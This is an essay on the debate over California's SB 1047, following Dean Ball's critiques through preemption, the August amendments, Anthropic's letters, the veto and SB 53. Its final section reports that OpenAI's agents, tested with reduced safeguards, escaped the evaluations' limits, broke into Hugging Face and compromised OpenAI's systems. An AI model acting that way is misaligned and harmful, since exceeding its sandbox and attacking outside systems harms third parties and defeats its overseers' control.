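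One of Ball's readers argued that having no regulator might be worse. If, say, someone caused a scandal by tricking a model into producing racist material, an existing agency would bend a little to appear to be acting. Without an agency, politicians would write new rules in a panic, and those rules would probably be broader and just as open to pressure from interest groups. The reader shared all of Ball's concerns and still preferred a minimal regulator. This argument is as speculative as Ball's own scenario, and a state with a regulator could also pass bad laws after a scandal. But Ball compared a regulator under pressure with no regulator, without considering what legislators would do under the same pressure.

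Political pressure could also bypass the agency. A commenter on Mowshowitz's guide to the bill imagined Newsom seeing a misleading image made by Grok, Elon Musk's xAI model, and telling the Attorney General to shut the model down. The commenter doubted that the amended bill would stop the state from using its powers for purposes unrelated to catastrophe. The final text limited civil penalties, which offered some protection because an official could no longer win a large fine just by finding a weakness in the paperwork.

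#### The Board of Frontier Models

In August, Ball wrote on Hyperdimensional that the Division "still exists in all but name". The new Board of Frontier Models could still issue safety guidelines. The governor would appoint five of its nine members and the legislature the other four. The bill required the Board to include expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Ball asked if this didn't make it obvious that the job belonged to the federal government.

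The Board did little to address Ball's objection about political pressure. Elected officials would have chosen all its members, so a teachers' union with influence over the governor might also influence the appointments. Other August changes, especially the limit on civil penalties and the $10 million floor for fine-tunes, did much more to prevent the expansion he feared. In his August post, Ball repeated the warning about political pressure without considering how far these changes had weakened it.

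### Federal preemption

Ball also doubted that a state should make these decisions. In their June article, Ball and Rozenshtein asked whether California, with a $60 billion budget deficit and government salaries, could recruit people able to oversee frontier AI. State legislators also lacked access to the classified intelligence they would need to weigh safety against national security. And if other states passed different rules, developers would face a patchwork of laws for products they distribute nationwide.

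Ball and Rozenshtein saw a more fundamental problem in letting a state decide how much risk to accept in return for faster progress. They argued that this is a question of values, and that because most of the leading developers are in California, its legislature could settle it for Americans who have no vote there. Congress had spent a year hearing about catastrophic risk, after which a group of senators recommended $32 billion for AI research and the enforcement of existing laws. Ball and Rozenshtein thought that Congress might have chosen not to regulate models, and that a state should not overrule that choice.

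They suggested three ways to preempt state laws on AI models:

- forbid states to hinder the distribution of open-weight models, and apply the same protection to closed models;
- leave mandatory technical standards to federal agencies, while letting states set conditions for their own purchases;
- limit state liability laws to a presumption that users are responsible for what they do with a model, which a claimant could rebut with evidence.

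States could still regulate particular uses of AI, such as in hiring. The authors admitted that no clear line separated such rules from rules about models, and that any preemption law would probably block some of both.

David Rubenstein, a professor of constitutional law at Washburn University, replied in July on a podcast by Ball, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism*. Rozenshtein had conceded that SB 1047 was probably constitutional. If so, Rubenstein said, whether to displace it was a political choice in which the states' representatives in Congress would have a say. Congress had tried and failed for about a decade to pass a general data privacy law. Meanwhile, California and more than a dozen other states passed their own, then resisted any federal law that offered weaker protection. He expected the same to happen with AI.

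Rubenstein also challenged the claim that a national decision would be more democratic. Rubenstein argued that 40 states had one-party control of their governments and could pass laws that suited their voters, while a single federal law might please only half the country. California also had its own interest, since the companies were there and a catastrophe could happen there. Its bill had also started a debate that Congress would not have had.

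Rozenshtein answered that the worldwide attention proved his point, because a state law that interests outsiders so much must affect them greatly. He accepted that California could regulate car emissions, since its residents breathe the smog, but he did not think bioweapons were a particularly Californian problem. That distinction is a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker one for stopping a state from acting when Congress has not, because a pandemic that threatens everyone also threatens Californians.

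Rubenstein doubted that Congress would bar states from regulating AI safety without replacing their laws, and thought preemption would have a better chance as part of a federal safety law. His prediction has held so far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recalled a moratorium proposed in 2025 that would have replaced most state AI laws with essentially nothing. It did not become law, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California who supported it, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner.

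He found one in Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. In June 2026 they published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described it as the latest of a growing number of federal proposals. The draft would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. In exchange, frontier developers would have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits under federal supervision. This is close to the division of labour Ball and Rozenshtein wanted, and it adds the federal safety rules their own proposal had left for later.

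The blurred line they had acknowledged soon caused problems. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to judge a state law by its practical effect, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court had done this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Under that test, the draft could override state rules protecting children from chatbots if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models. It would also stop states from responding to new dangers until 2029.

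In July, House members introduced a separate bill on audits and transparency drawn from the same draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Opponents have also fought attempts to override state laws without Congress. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) noted that EPIC had contested every federal preemption move since December 2025.

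By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws, and Congress had not replaced them with a national standard. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterms and were due to take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though they thought the new Congress might produce a federal standard.

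## The August compromise, the veto and what followed

### The two coalitions

By August 2024, SB 1047 had divided people who usually agreed about technology. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side. In his October conversation with Rozenshtein and colleagues, Ball also named as opponents technology libertarians, academics, open-weight developers, and the start-ups and investors who wanted open models to build on. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and thought it would duplicate federal work.

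Several members of Congress took the unusual step of opposing a state bill, including California Democrats Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren. Ball knew of no federal policymaker who supported it. Even after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the speaker of the California Assembly that "substantial problems" remained.

The supporters included the bill's three sponsors, other AI safety advocates, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Ball noted that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and, in his view, simply disliked AI. Astral Codex Ten also cited a poll, whose wording both sides had worked out together, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25.

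Ball opposed the bill, as Andreessen Horowitz did, but his position was less absolute. Calvin said the firm wanted no liability at all for model developers. In late August, Ball debated Calvin on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* and said he expected the law would eventually need rules for conduct, uses and models. He wanted faster technological progress, but he thought others who wanted it had no good plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. Some of them proposed releasing AGI openly and letting the systems fight one another, which Ball said "can't possibly be the plan."

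Ball was also kinder to the bill's supporters than many opponents were. The day after the veto, he wrote on Hyperdimensional that the AI safety movement was a "long-term friend" of people who hoped technology would improve the world, because it was broadly pro-science and sceptical of heavy state intervention. He thought many attacks on Wiener were unfair or overstated, though he faulted him for resisting changes to the bill's core until the very end. Ball had been less kind in August, when he suspected that the bill was really about making legislators "feel important".

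### Anthropic's letters

The August amendments owed much to a letter in which Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. Ball called this California's polite way of opposing a bill. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* listed the company's main requests, and Wiener met some of them:

- **Penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.** Wiener largely agreed, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred.
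- **No Frontier Model Division.** Wiener abolished it and moved some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency.
- **No perjury or criminal penalties.** Wiener removed the perjury provision.
- **No duty on data centres to check their customers.** Wiener kept the duty.

Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. It believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. It particularly valued the duty to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, since nothing then prevented a company from misdescribing its own tests. Anthropic already had such a plan, so this duty would have burdened it less than rivals without one, though the bill would have exposed Anthropic, like its rivals, to lawsuits.

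Anthropic's remaining worries overlapped with Ball's. It thought the binding rules for auditors could go wrong, and it urged the state not to "commandeer" the law for unrelated goals. It also thought the bill's supporters had paid too little attention to needless burdens until very late.

Ball had found Anthropic's first letter sensible. On Hyperdimensional, he wrote that he had wanted a workable compromise, partly to show that reasonable adults could still disagree and come to understand one another. He rejected the result because he thought the main flaws remained. The state would still issue safety guidelines, the standard of care was still unclear, and a good safety plan gave developers less protection than he believed Anthropic had proposed.

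Ball also raised a new problem. He feared that the bill might force developers to break federal law by handing over classified information, because some of them test their models for weapons risks with the federal government and the bill gave the Attorney General access to unredacted safety plans. A short exception could have dealt with this, and Anthropic did not include the problem among its remaining concerns.

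Ball admitted that perhaps no compromise would have satisfied him, because he had always considered the bill fundamentally flawed. On the podcast, however, he called it "very much improved" and said he was much less worried about political pressure on the regulator. By October, he was saying that whether a developer had taken reasonable care would largely depend on how its safety plan compared with its rivals' plans. In August he had complained that the bill lacked such a comparison.

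### The burden of proof

Ball also had a more basic objection that no redrafting could have answered. He believed policy should respond to known facts, and he pointed out that modern software had developed under two conditions: developers could release products without asking permission, and licences usually waived their liability. SB 1047 weakened both conditions only slightly, but he considered even this "a radical step" because it changed the basic policy and made further steps easier. In his view, the bill's supporters therefore had to meet a high burden of proof that the change was necessary, and he did not think they had met it.

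On the podcast, he said he wanted good evidence that AGI would arrive soon, or that AI capabilities would improve very dramatically over the next five to ten years. He knew clever people who expected this and were spending heavily on it. But he also saw merit in the argument of Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, that models only fit curves to their data and that progress would level off. If Casado was right, AI might not differ much from earlier software, and new liability would bring costs with little benefit.

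As an example, Ball described a cyberattack after which investigators might learn that the attacker had used a particular model but not what the model had contributed. An ambitious prosecutor could still bring a case, and one judge's poor ruling might set the standard for the whole country. Calvin replied that ordinary tort law already worked this way.

That reply matters because the burden of proof depends on how much the bill would have changed the law. If AI developers already owed reasonable care, SB 1047 would have changed less than Ball suggested. He answered that courts had made software companies hard to sue for negligence and might treat AI developers the same way, whereas the bill would settle the question against them. He was right that the law was uncertain, but that uncertainty weakens his claim that the bill would have overturned an established rule.

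His test was also difficult to meet because outsiders could hardly prove a danger without evidence of what models could do, and much of that evidence was inside the companies building them. In October he acknowledged a "substantial information asymmetry" between himself and those companies' staff. This was a good reason to require disclosure before anyone had proved a danger, and Ball himself came to favour doing so.

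#### Whether waiting is safe

Calvin compared AI with a newly discovered virus that might fizzle out or spread exponentially. He argued that shutting down society at once would be a mistake, but starting work on a vaccine would be sensible. Anyone who waited until the danger was "incredibly in your face", he said, would act far too late. He also warned that delay could produce worse laws, because after a frightening event a few national security officials might write the rules in private, without the public argument that had improved SB 1047.

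Ball accepted that this was a major risk of his approach, but he doubted that Congress would do nothing for three years while models did terrifying things. He cited how quickly the United States had reorganised its economy during the COVID pandemic. Steve Newman, another guest, drew the opposite lesson from COVID, arguing that the government had neglected cheap preparations for the next pandemic, such as better monitoring, because people were tired of the subject.

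The response to COVID supports both men's arguments, since the government acted quickly once people were dying but did much less to prepare for the next outbreak. Ball's approach works if clear warnings come well before the first disaster. Anthropic was less confident that they would. It thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

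### The votes and the veto

Published vote counts differ slightly. The official history, reproduced in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, records these votes:

| Date (2024) | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate passes the bill | 32 | 1 |
| 28 August | Assembly passes the amended bill | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate accepts the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it twenty days later. In his message, he agreed with Ball on less than the veto might suggest.

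Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". Ball agreed that the threshold was a poor guide to danger, citing OpenAI's o1 models, but he did not want the state to regulate more models. Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's objection, because the governor had recently worried about the bill's chilling effect and would have been even less likely to sign a broader one.

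Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, which sounds like Ball's demand for known facts. But Newsom also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. Ball, by contrast, wanted the government to hold back until it had evidence that the danger was real.

Ball thought regulating frontier AI was a job for the federal government, but Newsom said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

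Newsom objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Ball considered rules based on those distinctions a greater threat than SB 1047.

There is no evidence that Ball's writing influenced the veto. Newsom's veto message named no critics of the bill, and neither Astral Codex Ten nor Mowshowitz credited Ball. Astral Codex Ten suspected Ron Conway, a technology investor and major Newsom donor, and named the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan as other influential opponents, but much of this was guesswork by the bill's supporters. Mowshowitz suggested concern for the industry, successful lobbying and Newsom's presidential ambitions.

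The critics' effect on the bill is easier to trace. Calvin said that people arguing online had helped change which models the bill covered. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, gave Ball and other critics some of the credit for the improved text.

### Rules for uses and rules for conduct

Ball called the veto wise because the bill tried to do too much at once, but he was uneasy about what might replace it. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills that session and promised more regulation, and Ball believed him. He feared that the state would write rules for AI in dentistry, plumbing and every other trade before firms had worked out how to use it.

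Ball's example was a 2023 executive order from Newsom that required companies bidding for state contracts to describe how they used generative AI. Ball compared this with asking applicants to list every way they used a computer, and thought some would avoid AI to escape the paperwork. He argued that limiting such rules to "high-stakes" uses would not help much, because officials define such terms broadly. The official list of critical infrastructure, for example, includes casinos and ballparks.

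In October, Ball used deepfakes as an example of how his preferred conduct-based regulation would work. Not all states protect a person's name, image and likeness against malicious imitation. Those that don't could make it unlawful to knowingly distribute a malicious deepfake of someone, without needing new rules for every business that edits video.

Rozenshtein replied that regulation by use was "the only potential future". He gave the example of lawyers who use AI, who must still check that the cases they cite exist. Lawyers had that duty long before AI, so the example fits Ball's approach better than the label "regulation by use". Ball conceded that nobody else had adopted his distinction.

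Mowshowitz praised Ball for seeing the danger in use-based rules but thought such rules would also fail to prevent catastrophes, because terrorists would ignore them. The same objection applies to conduct-based rules. A deepfake law can still be useful after the first victims come forward, but a law against bioterrorism does little good after a pandemic has begun. Ball later made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks. He mocked the idea that it was enough to hold the terrorist liable: "I look forward to suing them." He now said that AI companies also had some responsibility for reducing well-known risks.

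### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Ball suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces. He thought audits of frontier developers, whistleblower protections and some form of transparency could each lead to something sensible, preferably in federal law. He and a friend were also writing a transparency proposal to help the public learn what the leading companies knew, without taking their intellectual property or harming national security.

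He urged the safety movement not to respond to its defeat by joining unions and campaigners against disinformation in a broad attack on AI. In 2025, Wiener returned with a narrower bill, SB 53, which drew on the report of a working group Newsom had set up after the veto. Labour groups, safety groups and Anthropic supported it, but it remained focused on frontier models. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

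SB 53 relies on disclosure. Its main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill prescribes no particular safety standards. Legislators dropped mandatory audits and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

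The law therefore included two of the three ideas Ball had wanted to keep. It also casts further doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. He had objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them, but he later signed a law with the same compute threshold, lighter duties and no test based on use.

Ball told 80,000 Hours that he was "quite supportive" of SB 53, though he still disliked its compute threshold. He said he had changed his position partly because the new bill was less contentious and he and the people behind SB 1047 had come to understand each other better. He had also concluded from OpenAI's o1, within about a month of the August amendments, that superhuman coding or mathematics was in sight. This fit his 2024 promise to update his views if new evidence appeared.

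He also softened his judgement of SB 1047, saying he had been "moderately opposed" to the final version and that there had been a plausible case for it. His remaining reasons for opposing it were that the liability provisions were premature, that the compute threshold was badly chosen, and that he had been less sure than others about the nature of the catastrophic risks. He thought little had been lost through the veto, because no catastrophe had occurred that the bill would have prevented.

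Ball still believed that democratic governments should mostly react to events, and still feared that interest groups would capture a new regulator. He was more interested in private organisations that would supervise developers under government oversight, although he was only "65% to 70% happy" with that idea.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, after Ball had given that assessment, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reported that the agents escaped the tests' intended limits and also compromised OpenAI's own research systems.

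No customer had misused a model, so the incident has little bearing on Ball's main objection to SB 1047, which concerned liability for other people's crimes. It is more relevant to his view of models that act on their own. In 2024, he described the bill as assuming that a model might "wake up" during training and start harming people. A year later, he still thought it unlikely that a model would go rogue and turn against humanity. The break-in fell far short of that, but it showed that agents could attack an outside company without anyone asking them to.

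SB 1047 might not have prevented the incident. The bill used the same 10^26 threshold that, according to Anthropic's McCandlish, left the incident outside existing regulation. It also banned the use of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but exempted reasonable evaluation. A covered developer would still have had to have a safety plan and take reasonable care, and a court would have had to decide whether testing agents with reduced safeguards was reasonable.

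Courts may soon consider similar questions. On 29 September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that it had "straightforwardly violated California law" (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). California filed its own suit on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly tested experimental technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the lawsuit concerned a problem facing "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

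If the law group wins under general California law, Ball will have a good example of a court holding a developer responsible without a statute like SB 1047. But the ruling would come only after the agents had broken in, which was Calvin's objection to waiting.
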